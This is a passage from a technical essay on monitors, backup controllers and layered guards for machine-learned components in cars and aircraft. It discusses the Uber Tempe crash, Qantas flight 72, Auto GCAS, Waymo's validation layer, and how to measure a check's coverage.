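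These tests show that the mechanism works, but they cannot provide a failure probability. Even if the ten runs were independent samples of real driving, having no collisions would be compatible with a collision rate of up to 26% per run, at 95% confidence. But all the runs took place in clear daylight without traffic. Bansal and colleagues assume that the sensors work, the detected lanes are correct, and obstacles stand still. They note that the guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, as on a motorway. It doesn't hold for a pedestrian who walks into the car's path, and they describe crossing traffic as an open problem.

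### Objections from aviation

Cima and colleagues accept that a monitor with a backup can be a valid solution where such a design is possible. One of their examples is a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft along a centreline. The monitor stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation place it too far from the line, if the output of a conventional image-processing program differs greatly from the network's, or if the image looks unlike the training data. But they doubt that engineers can apply this design to every complex function.

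A taxiing aircraft or a car can brake to a standstill, but standing still may not be safe on a runway or a motorway. Reaching a safer place can be as demanding as normal driving. To pull over from the middle lane, a car has to find a gap in the traffic, using the perception that may just have failed. Two dangers can also require opposite actions, as when a pedestrian is ahead and a lorry is close behind. Hobbs and colleagues discuss a similar conflict for aircraft, where a backup that avoids the ground may fly into a prohibited zone. Engineers can design one backup that accounts for both dangers, but it will be more complex and expensive.

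Cima and colleagues also argue that recognising danger may be as hard as the original task. To notice that another aircraft has entered the runway, a monitor needs much the same perception as the system it monitors. Sha's sorting example avoids this difficulty because checking that a list is sorted is easy, whereas checking that a road is empty is much like looking for pedestrians. The laser detector in Perception Simplex partly solves the problem because it only has to detect whether an object is present, but this means the car may also brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

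If a monitor has to be that complex, Cima and colleagues expect engineers to achieve more by improving the main system. Whether they are right depends on how often the monitor and the main system make the same errors. Suppose engineers can either halve a pedestrian detector's 1% miss rate or add a second detector that is no better than the first. Adding the second detector prevents more misses if it catches more than half of the pedestrians the first one misses, but it also adds false alarms.

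The combined system may even be less safe than the original one. Its parts can interact in unexpected ways, and the switchover may cause behaviour that is hard to analyse. Cima and colleagues compare this with the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, where, in their view, maintenance and safety testing triggered a failure of the same kind of architecture. The comparison is loose. A closer example is the Airbus A300 whose automatic reset blanked the pilots' displays during a stall. Engineers who add a backup therefore still have to analyse the whole system.

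Even a perfect monitor only detects the complex part's failures and doesn't make them less frequent. A car that has to make a safe stop every few minutes is of little use. Cima and colleagues would instead give the learned part as small a task as possible, such as processing single images, and hold it to a high standard together with its tracking and its detection of unusual inputs.

### Several guards in succession

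In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. They argue that engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works. Engineers don't have this knowledge of a learned component, so they should treat it as an untrusted black box and check it from outside. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome further work on the model itself but think it provides little credible assurance.

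*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the architecture in more detail. It distinguishes systems by whether engineers can assure the guard, and proposes several layers of guards, with an assured backup behind the others. A complex guard can then intervene early and gently, while a simple one behind it acts only in an emergency. This partly answers the objection that recognising danger is too hard for a simple monitor, because the first guard doesn't have to be simple.

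A simple backup controller still has to perceive its surroundings, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede in their 2025 paper that a guard may itself need machine learning to do so. They want such a guard to differ from the main system and to be demonstrably more reliable. But if engineers could demonstrate high reliability for a learned guard, they could presumably do the same for a learned detector. The case for layering guards is stronger when each needs only modest reliability and they fail in different situations.

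A series of guards, like a vote, is less reliable when its members find the same cases difficult. If the last guard is the short radar program from the first section, it may miss the same pedestrians as the learned parts before it, such as those half hidden behind parked cars. Engineers can prove that the program brakes for every obstacle the radar reports, but they can't learn from this proof how many pedestrians the radar will miss.

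## What has happened with such stages in real vehicles and aircraft?

Accident reports describe, often second by second, how a post-processing stage failed. Evidence that such stages have worked comes mostly from the companies and air forces that develop or use them, and it is usually less detailed.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She appears to have worn a dark coat, like the man in the running example, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 metres away, and that the system tracked her until the impact. The car failed to brake in time because of how its software processed these detections.

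The system predicted each object's path from its class and its earlier positions. When the class changed, the tracker discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It treated objects of unknown class as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
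| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown in turn | Along the left lane and standing still in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Until the last row, the system never predicted that she would walk in front of the car. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The wrong classes would have mattered much less if the tracker had kept her earlier positions, which showed something moving steadily across the road. (Piazzoni and colleagues later reproduced this kind of tracking failure in the simulation described earlier.)

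The recorded speeds show that the lost history reduced the car's chance of stopping in time. At 2.5 seconds before the impact, the car was about 47 metres away and could still have stopped in about 42 metres within the system's own braking limits. One second later, it could no longer stop in time within those limits.

Another stage then delayed the response. The system was allowed to brake at no more than 7 m/s² and to increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the system treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to take over. Uber told the investigators it had added this delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

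The suppression began 1.2 seconds before the impact. When it ended, the system still could not avoid the collision within the limits, and it was designed in such cases to sound an alert and slow down gradually instead of braking as hard as it could. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because the system would still not have braked hard for a collision it could not avoid. The recorded speeds suggest that if the car had braked as hard as its limits allowed from the start of the emergency, it would have hit her at 50 to 55 km/h, or at about 35 km/h with the faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash. She might also have had time to walk clear.

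The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre can be reasonable in a system under development, because false alarms are expected. It objected to combining the delay with a rule against braking when braking could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. Uber had reduced the harm from false alarms by relying almost entirely on a human fallback, which failed.

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Whatever caused those collisions, they show that a car that brakes unexpectedly can't rely on the driver behind to stop in time.

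### The emergency brake that Uber switched off

The car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency braking, a separate system that could have served as a backup. Uber disabled it during automated driving because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so each could have misread the other's signals. Also, no rule set which command the brakes would follow if the two systems conflicted.

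Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on and with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. It braked only 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, but slowing down gave her time to get past. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which favours its system. However, the British test organisation Thatcham Research repeated the situation on a closed track with a dummy and the same model of car. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

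Before resuming testing in December 2018, Uber changed its tracker to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed, and removed the one-second delay. The system now braked hard even when this could only reduce the speed of a collision. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which braking commands took priority, so that Volvo's system could stay on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 40 km/h, down from 72 km/h, on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about false alarms in ordinary traffic.

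### A filter that let a rare pattern through

The second accident, which involved no machine learning, happened on 7 October 2008. Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched nose down. *In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traced this to a faulty sensor unit and a filter that failed to handle the fault.

The aircraft had three units that measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle is too large, the wing stalls, so a falsely high reading can make the flight computers push the nose down. The computers compared the three readings and processed them as follows:

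1. If all three agreed, the computers used the average of the first two.
2. If the first or second differed significantly from the other two, the computers used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds.

Using a stored value for 1.2 seconds handles a single false reading, or spike, very well, because the spike is over before the stored value expires. But a second spike from the same unit can get through if it comes just as the stored value expires.

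On flight 72, the first unit began producing spikes in all its measurements, probably because its processor was attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. It marked the false angles as valid. Two minutes later, two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, and the computers commanded a dive. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the dive threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later.

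The other two units worked correctly throughout, so the median of the three readings would have stayed close to the true angle however often the faulty unit produced spikes. The weakness was in the timing rule, which worked for isolated errors but not for a unit that kept producing them. The ATSB found that Airbus's reviews, safety assessment and tests in 1991 and 1992 had not fully considered frequent spikes. According to a separate ATSB notice (2011), Airbus has since redesigned the calculation so that false data from any one unit cannot affect it.

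How well the filter performed depends on what we count. It stopped nearly all individual spikes, and this accident was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the weakness led to a dive. But the sensor fault had occurred on only three flights, and one of them ended in an accident. The filter's record is much worse when measured per flight with a faulty unit, although three flights are too few to estimate a rate.

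The ATSB classified the effect as hazardous and found its frequency acceptable under the certification rules. One event in 28 million hours is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, below the limit of 10⁻⁷ on the aviation scale in the first section. With only one event, though, the true rate could be as high as 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ at 95% confidence, so even 28 million hours are not quite enough to show that the filter met its target.

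### An override for pilots

The clearest success is a system that protects fighter aircraft from errors by their human pilots. Pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns or lose track of which way is up, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Air Force Magazine, such crashes caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Air Force had added six warning systems to the aircraft, but the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and many warnings came so early that pilots ignored them or switched the system off.

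The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control instead. It is a backup controller of the kind described in the previous section, with the pilot in the place of the untrusted model:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain.
2. In flight, the system uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on the map, and finds the highest points of the terrain ahead.
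3. It constantly calculates the path that the aircraft would take if it began a recovery.
4. If this path is about to touch the terrain, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

The Air Force began to install Auto GCAS in F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months. Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft on its web page *Auto GCAS*. The head of the company's Israeli division gave the same numbers in December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would also get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy plans to install it in two of its jets.

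These counts come from organisations with an interest in the system, and each save depends on a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is unusually easy to defend here, because the system acts only when less than a second remains. Calculating the share of crashes that the system prevents would also require the number that it failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of such fatal crashes. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe 98% as a design goal based on past accidents.

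### How the Air Force avoided needless interventions

Preventing collisions was only the third of the system's design goals. In *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (2009), Mark Skoog, who managed the project at NASA, lists them in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system may only act if it is reasonably certain not to make the situation worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

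This order makes sense because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, which reduces its coverage to zero.

To find out when an intervention would be a nuisance, the developers had pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots also rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Earlier systems had used height above the ground as their criterion, but the tests showed that time was the useful measure. Pilots wanted to pull up at least about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still recover. Lyons and colleagues call this interval the nuisance budget.

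The developers set the system to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds remain. A pilot who is in control will normally have pulled up at least 0.7 seconds earlier, so the system rarely interferes. If the pilot has done nothing by then, they almost certainly need help. The threshold therefore separates the two cases well, which few of the monitors for learned models did.

Uber's system also used a delay to avoid false alarms, but its delay started later. Auto GCAS waits only while a recovery is still possible, then acts at once. Uber's system started its one-second wait only when avoiding the collision required more braking than the system was allowed to use. The wait could therefore help only if the danger went away by itself or the operator stepped in.

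The Air Force tested its approach extensively. By 2009, a test aircraft had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries with over 40 pilots in 22 years of development. The system had also saved that aircraft from a real crash in 1995. Later changes to the predicted paths and altitude margins further reduced needless interventions and extended the protection, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose main reason for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms. The researchers also warn that pilots who trust it too much may fly more aggressively, which would offset part of the safety gain.

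Auto GCAS has an easier task than a check on a pedestrian detector. The ground doesn't move. The system's map and navigation data don't depend on what the pilot sees or believes, so it is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as a disoriented pilot. Pulling up is also nearly always a safe fallback for a fighter.

The task is harder when these conditions do not hold. A pull-up can cause a collision with another aircraft, so a companion system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine manoeuvres. Air Force Magazine describes further work to stop the two systems from giving conflicting commands. A heavily loaded transport aircraft may be unable to climb over a mountain and have to turn away instead.

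### Checks around learned driving models

Driverless-car companies now need to catch the errors of a learned model that does most of the driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, describes its solution in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). A generative model proposes a trajectory (the path and speed the car should follow over the next few seconds), and a separate validation layer in the car verifies it.

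According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the layer checks every proposed trajectory against fixed physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo calls the layer independent, but it is also based on AI and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

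The design therefore resembles the layered guards that Bloomfield and Rushby propose more than the original Simplex architecture, which has a small verified backup. Some of the checks are easy to get right, such as whether a planned turn is too tight for the car's speed. But the collision check depends on where the pedestrians are, so, like the switch in a Simplex design, it can't make up for pedestrians its perception has missed.

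Waymo protects against such misses mainly by combining cameras, laser sensors and radar, which fail in different conditions. Radar, for instance, still works in fog that blocks a camera's view. But the company has also replaced many specialised models with a few large ones. This probably makes each model better, but it lets a single weakness affect more of the car's functions at once.

Waymo presents the validation layer as an advantage over competitors who use one "end-to-end" model that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". The argument is reasonable and fits the error rates in the earlier sections. Waymo also has a commercial interest in making it, because the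 company has spent more than 15 years on a complicated system and its rivals hope to catch up with a simpler one.

### Why fleet crash rates cannot settle the matter

*ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, the cars had between 82% and 92% fewer crashes in three categories: those that deployed an airbag, those with injuries, and those with serious injuries or worse.

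These figures compare a whole system with human drivers, so nobody can tell from them how much any one part contributed. Besides the effect of the validation layer, they include the effects of the sensors, the maps, the driving model, the choice of routes and a computer that never gets tired or drunk.

A fleet could have one crash per million miles because its model makes one dangerous error in that distance and its check never catches anything, or because the model makes ten and the check catches nine, with a fallback that always works. Removing the check would change nothing in the first case but cause ten times as many crashes in the second.

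An experiment that switched off the check in half of the cars could in principle tell the two cases apart, but it would endanger the public and need a very large fleet. If serious crashes happen once in 50 million miles with the check and twice as often without it, 170 million miles divided equally between the two groups would produce an average of 1.7 crashes with the check and 3.4 without it. In about 30% of such experiments, the cars with the check would have at least as many crashes as the cars without it, by chance.

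Comparing crash rates before and after a change is safer but rarely shows the effect of a single stage, because companies change many things at once. After the Tempe crash, Uber altered its tracker and its emergency braking, switched Volvo's system back on, put a second person in each car and lowered the top speed, so even a large fall in crashes would not have shown which change was responsible.

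Rates for one type of accident are more informative than overall accident rates. The six warning systems in the F-16 addressed only collisions with the ground, so the unchanged rate of those collisions was evidence that the systems weren't working. Even so, more dangerous flying over the same period could have hidden a benefit.

Records of individual interventions come closest to measuring a stage's effect. Each time a check rejects a trajectory, the company can simulate what would have happened if the car had followed it, much as Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with its emergency brake switched on. These simulations give an estimate of how many crashes the check prevented and how many of its interventions were unnecessary. The estimate leaves out errors that the check missed but that caused no harm, and it is accurate only if the simulated pedestrians and drivers behave like real ones.

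## Can the benefit be shown by testing the model and the check separately?

Fleet records rarely isolate the effect of one stage, so engineers would like to determine it before release by testing each stage separately. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in one set of tests, and the emergency brake behind it catches 99% of misses in another. Multiplying 1/10,000 by the remaining 1% gives one uncaught miss in a million encounters.

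The multiplication is correct if the 99% refers to the misses of this particular model. It is a mistake to take the figure from other misses, such as those of an earlier version. Developers can make this mistake when they retrain the model, measure its new miss rate and keep the old figure for the brake because nobody has changed the brake. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) describes this reasoning and calls it illusory. The reasoning is appealing because each number seems fairly easy to measure and the argument seems to hold after the model is updated.

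### A safer driver and a less effective brake

Terrosi and colleagues tested the argument in the driving simulator CARLA. A single neural network that had learned by trial and error drove the car. The safety monitor was a conventional program with its own laser sensor. It located obstacles, estimated their relative speed from two successive scans, and braked when the car came too close to stop safely.

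Five versions of the network, saved at different stages of its training, each drove the same 2,400 trips. The trips covered every combination of 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. A trip ended at the destination or at the first collision.

Terrosi and colleagues tested the monitor by recording the network's commands and replaying them. Repeating the trips with the monitor switched on would have been unfair, because an early false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation from arising. During the replay, the monitor could raise alarms at any time, but it could brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. Its coverage was the share of these crashes that it prevented. The table averages the results over the four levels of traffic.

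| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.17 |

The stage 5 network crashed 31% less often than the stage 2 network without the monitor, but 13% more often with it. The order reversed at all four levels of traffic, most clearly with twice as many vehicles as normal and no extra pedestrians. In that traffic, the stage 5 network had 26% fewer crashes by itself and 18% more with the monitor. Engineers who had measured coverage at stage 2 and reused that figure at stage 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre when the actual rate was 0.174, an underestimate of 39%.

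Over 1,000 kilometres, the stage 2 network would cause about 449 crashes that the monitor prevents and 154 that it doesn't. For stage 5, the figures are 244 and 174. The later network would therefore cause far fewer crashes that the monitor prevents, but slightly more that it doesn't. If training had only removed crashes, the monitor's coverage might still have fallen, but the car could not have become less safe.

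Coverage can fall even as the system gets safer. Between stages 1 and 5 it fell from 73% to 58%, yet the car with the monitor crashed a third less often. Engineers should therefore compare versions by how often the car crashes with the monitor, not by coverage.

Without the monitor, the simulated car crashed every one to two and a half kilometres, and all five networks came from one course of training. The large fall in coverage is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 13% rise in crashes is less certain. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is in real cars. This proof is enough to refute a safety argument that relies on the effect never happening.

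Their method also meant that the monitor could not cause accidents. It raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1% of the time steps, which at ten steps per second averages one every 10 to 25 seconds. The alarms probably came in bursts, but a real car that braked so often would be dangerous. Terrosi and colleagues mention another way a better driver could make the car less safe. It might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely if the monitor did not respond with emergency braking.

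### Why a check has no coverage of its own

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, argue that a check's coverage can be defined only for a specific component. This goes further than advising engineers to measure coverage again after retraining.

In a variation on their example, suppose a program calculates the sine of a number and a check rejects every result above 1, since no sine can be larger. The check has perfect coverage if the program's errors are all results such as 1.2, but no coverage if they are all results such as 0.5 where 0.8 would be right.

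*WAtcher* (2026) reports a similar contrast within one robot-arm system. Its safety layer checks planned movements against fixed limits and the exact geometry of the simulated scene. In 400 trials with matching starting conditions, the layer reduced the number of trials in which the robot exceeded a motion limit from 8 to 1. But the number in which an object lost its support fell only from 56 to 49, because the layer does not calculate whether a grip will hold. If developers retrained the robot to stay within its motion limits, the share of these two kinds of event that the layer prevents would fall from about 22% to 13%, even though the layer was unchanged.

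Popov and Strigini also identify the only kind of improvement that is certain to help: the new version must be right whenever the old one was, and on some other occasions too. A programmer who corrects one line may be able to show that the change meets this condition. Retraining usually adjusts the whole network, so it can correct a thousand errors that the check would have caught and introduce a few that the check will miss.

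### How many tests it takes

Engineers could avoid the problem by measuring coverage on the errors of the version they intend to release. If the true coverage were 0.99, the check would catch n errors in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. Engineers would therefore need the check to catch 299 errors without missing one to show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 0.99. The next table shows how many encounters with pedestrians it takes, on average, to collect enough errors.

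| Coverage to be shown | Errors needed, all caught | Encounters if the model misses 1 in 100 | Encounters if the model misses 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 2,900 | 290,000 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 29,900 | 2.99 million |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 299,500 | 29.95 million |

With the figures from the tempting argument, the engineers need about 3 million encounters. Testing the whole system directly, to show that it fails at most once in a million encounters, also takes about 3 million encounters, all without a failure.

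Showing with 95% confidence that an event has a probability of at most q takes about 3/q trials in which the event doesn't happen. When the engineers test for coverage c, each trial is a model error, and the event is the check missing it. They therefore need about 3/(1 − c) errors, all caught by the check. Each error takes 1/p encounters to find on average, so they need about 3/(p(1 − c)) encounters in total. Testing the whole system directly would take the same number, because p(1 − c) is the failure probability they want to show for it.

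The direct test is better than testing the model and the check separately. It needs no estimate of the model's miss rate, and it can include failures of the fallback and harm from false alarms. With separate tests, engineers who are 95% confident in the miss rate and 95% confident in the coverage can be sure of only 90% confidence that both are right. If the check misses one error during its test, the test needs 473 errors instead of 299 to support the same claim, or about 4.7 million encounters.

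The car in the earlier example depended on its detector once every 1,000 hours and had to handle 99% of the detector's misses to meet a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. At a miss rate of 1%, collecting 299 misses would take about 30 million hours of driving, or almost three and a half years for a thousand cars driving day and night.

Coverage is easy to measure only when the model makes many errors. An early version that misses one pedestrian in ten produces 299 errors in about 3,000 encounters, but the Terrosi experiment shows why engineers cannot assume that the coverage measured on that version applies to the finished model.

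### Producing errors faster

Separate tests save effort if engineers can produce errors faster than they occur on the road, for example in simulation. If each encounter lasts ten seconds, 3 million encounters take about 8,300 hours to simulate in real time, or less than nine hours when split across 1,000 computers. But it is difficult to show that the model makes the same errors, in the same proportions, in the simulator as on the road.

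Engineers can also introduce errors deliberately, which is called fault injection. For example, they could delete the pedestrian's box from the detector's output and test whether the car still brakes. This produces 299 errors in an afternoon, however low the model's real miss rate is.

Popov and Strigini describe a case where fault injection gives trustworthy figures. Cosmic rays occasionally disturb a computer's circuits, and engineers can test its protection by exposing it to stronger radiation of the same kind. Faults become more frequent, but there is no reason to expect the mixture of faults to change. The main limit is that a second fault must not occur before the computer has dealt with the first.

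They find no comparable argument for design mistakes. Testers may insert bugs common in other programs, but those need not resemble the bugs in the program being tested. Even a comparison between products can be wrong, since the best product may perform worst on the inserted bugs. A learned model's misses result from its data and training, so they are more like design mistakes than radiation faults.

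Suppose the engineers delete the model's detection boxes at random in ordinary traffic, where most pedestrians are in plain view, and a radar-based brake responds correctly all 299 times. But one in five of the model's real misses involves a person half hidden behind a parked car, and the radar finds only half of these people. Real coverage is then at most 0.9, and undetected misses are ten times as frequent as the engineers believe.

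Small gaps in the test also matter. Suppose the check leaves 1% of misses undetected in testing. If 1% of the real misses are of a kind that the test left out, and the check catches none of them, the undetected share doubles to about 2%. Engineers who want to claim higher coverage therefore have to know more precisely what the real errors look like.

Failed tests are easier to interpret than successful ones. If the car doesn't brake after a realistic deletion, the engineers have found a weakness they can repair. Popov and Strigini therefore consider fault injection useful for improving a check, even where it cannot measure the check's coverage.

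The effect of an error also depends on who is using the system. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) reports injecting faults into a simulation of insulin pump control software with no additional monitor. Overall, 33.9% of the faults led to a hazard, but the share ranged from 6.7% to 92.4% across ten simulated patients. The average would be a poor guide for a clinic whose patients mostly resemble the one with the highest share.

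### Tests that match real use

Littlewood and Rushby set two conditions for using tests to support a claim about failure probability. The tests must follow the operational profile, meaning that testers select each situation with the same probability as it has in operation, and testers must have a reliable way to decide whether the system handled it correctly. When both conditions hold, Littlewood and Rushby consider it feasible to show failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

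Engineers have long tested conventional software this way. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) found only two recent studies that explicitly tested machine-learning components this way. Most tests of learned models are instead designed to find as many errors as possible. That helps developers improve the model, but the number of errors found is weak evidence of how often errors will occur in use.

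Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small regions and estimate how often inputs from each region occur in operation and what share of them the model gets wrong. Multiplying these two numbers for each region and adding up the results gives the probability of an error on a random input in operation. Engineers can therefore test difficult regions intensively without exaggerating the overall error rate, provided they know how common those regions are.

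That knowledge can become outdated. In the earlier example, the detector and the check both did much worse at dusk than by day. If the share of encounters at dusk rises from 10% to 30% in winter, the detector's miss rate rises from 1% to 2.6% and the check's coverage falls from 32% to 22%. Undetected misses become three times as frequent, although neither the detector nor the check has changed.

Rare situations are a harder problem. Suppose one encounter in a million involves a person lying in the road, and the system always fails to brake. These encounters alone use up the allowance of one failure in a million. If the testers forget to include them, the system can pass 3 million tests, or even 3 billion, despite this weakness.

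### A check that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers can multiply two separately established numbers. Their work came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, each able to shut down the reactor. The first had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults, and was required to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The second was hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

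For the second system, they therefore replace the question of how often it fails with the question of whether it can ever fail. They call it perfect if it has no fault that could cause a dangerous failure, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that the first system fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the second is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. The reactor stays in danger only if both systems fail on the same demand.
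2. The second system can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, which is that an imperfect second system fails every time the first one does.
4. Whether the second system is imperfect does not vary from one demand to the next. Knowing that it is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether the first will fail on this particular demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

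P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The two probabilities can be multiplied here because a difficult demand cannot make a perfect system imperfect, and step 3 already assumes that an imperfect second system fails whenever the first does. Two ordinary failure probabilities cannot be multiplied this way, because a difficult demand makes both systems more likely to fail. If p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, there is a 99% chance that the protection never fails and a 1% chance that it is no better than the first system alone, so the average failure probability is 1 in 100,000.

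This average includes uncertainty about which of the two cases is true. If the second system at a particular plant has a fault, the plant's protection may fail once in 1,000 demands, a hundred times more often than calculated.

Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for causes that could defeat both systems, such as a misunderstood safety requirement:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which raises the result in the example to about 2 in 100,000. Showing the first system's failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests, whereas showing 2 in 100,000 directly would take about 150,000. But even if p_A and p_B were both 1 in 10,000, and their product 1 in 100 million, C would prevent the engineers from claiming better than about 1 in 100,000.

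The term also covers dependence between assessors' beliefs about the two systems. If they find that the first system failed a test because its designers misunderstood a requirement, they should trust the second one less too. In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo treat such doubts differently, by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. If assessors are 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is, they can be 85% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 100 million.

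### What the argument demands of the check

Claiming that the check is perfect requires much more than a good test record. The check must be very simple, its specification must describe the real danger, and engineers need strong evidence, preferably a machine-checked proof, that the implementation meets the specification. A single test failure disproves the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole check. With good evidence, they consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible.

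The argument requires that the check could plausibly be perfect, which rules out a learned check. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that failures of learned models are too easy to find for perfection to be plausible. The model can still be the first system, since the argument requires only its failure probability. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, relax the condition to a "quasi-perfect" check, which fails so rarely that the difference from perfection has no practical importance. Few learned models would meet that condition either.

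A program can also correctly implement a bad rule. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled fuel transfer, and the one that the system rated healthier could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Proving that the warning computer followed this rule would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have given a much earlier warning and would probably cause few false alarms.

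Sensing is the main obstacle for a pedestrian detector, as it was for backup controllers. Littlewood and Rushby explain that how well a measurement reflects the real event varies from one situation to another, so perfection is the wrong concept for it.

Suppose a camera model misses 1% of pedestrians, and a short program brakes whenever the radar picks up an echo. The program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and the radar fails to register 5% of the people the camera missed. The program then accounts for at most 1 failure in 100,000 encounters, while the radar accounts for 50. Engineers can establish the program's chance of being imperfect by studying the program. The radar's 5% is an ordinary coverage figure, which depends on which pedestrians this camera model misses.

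### Testing again after every update

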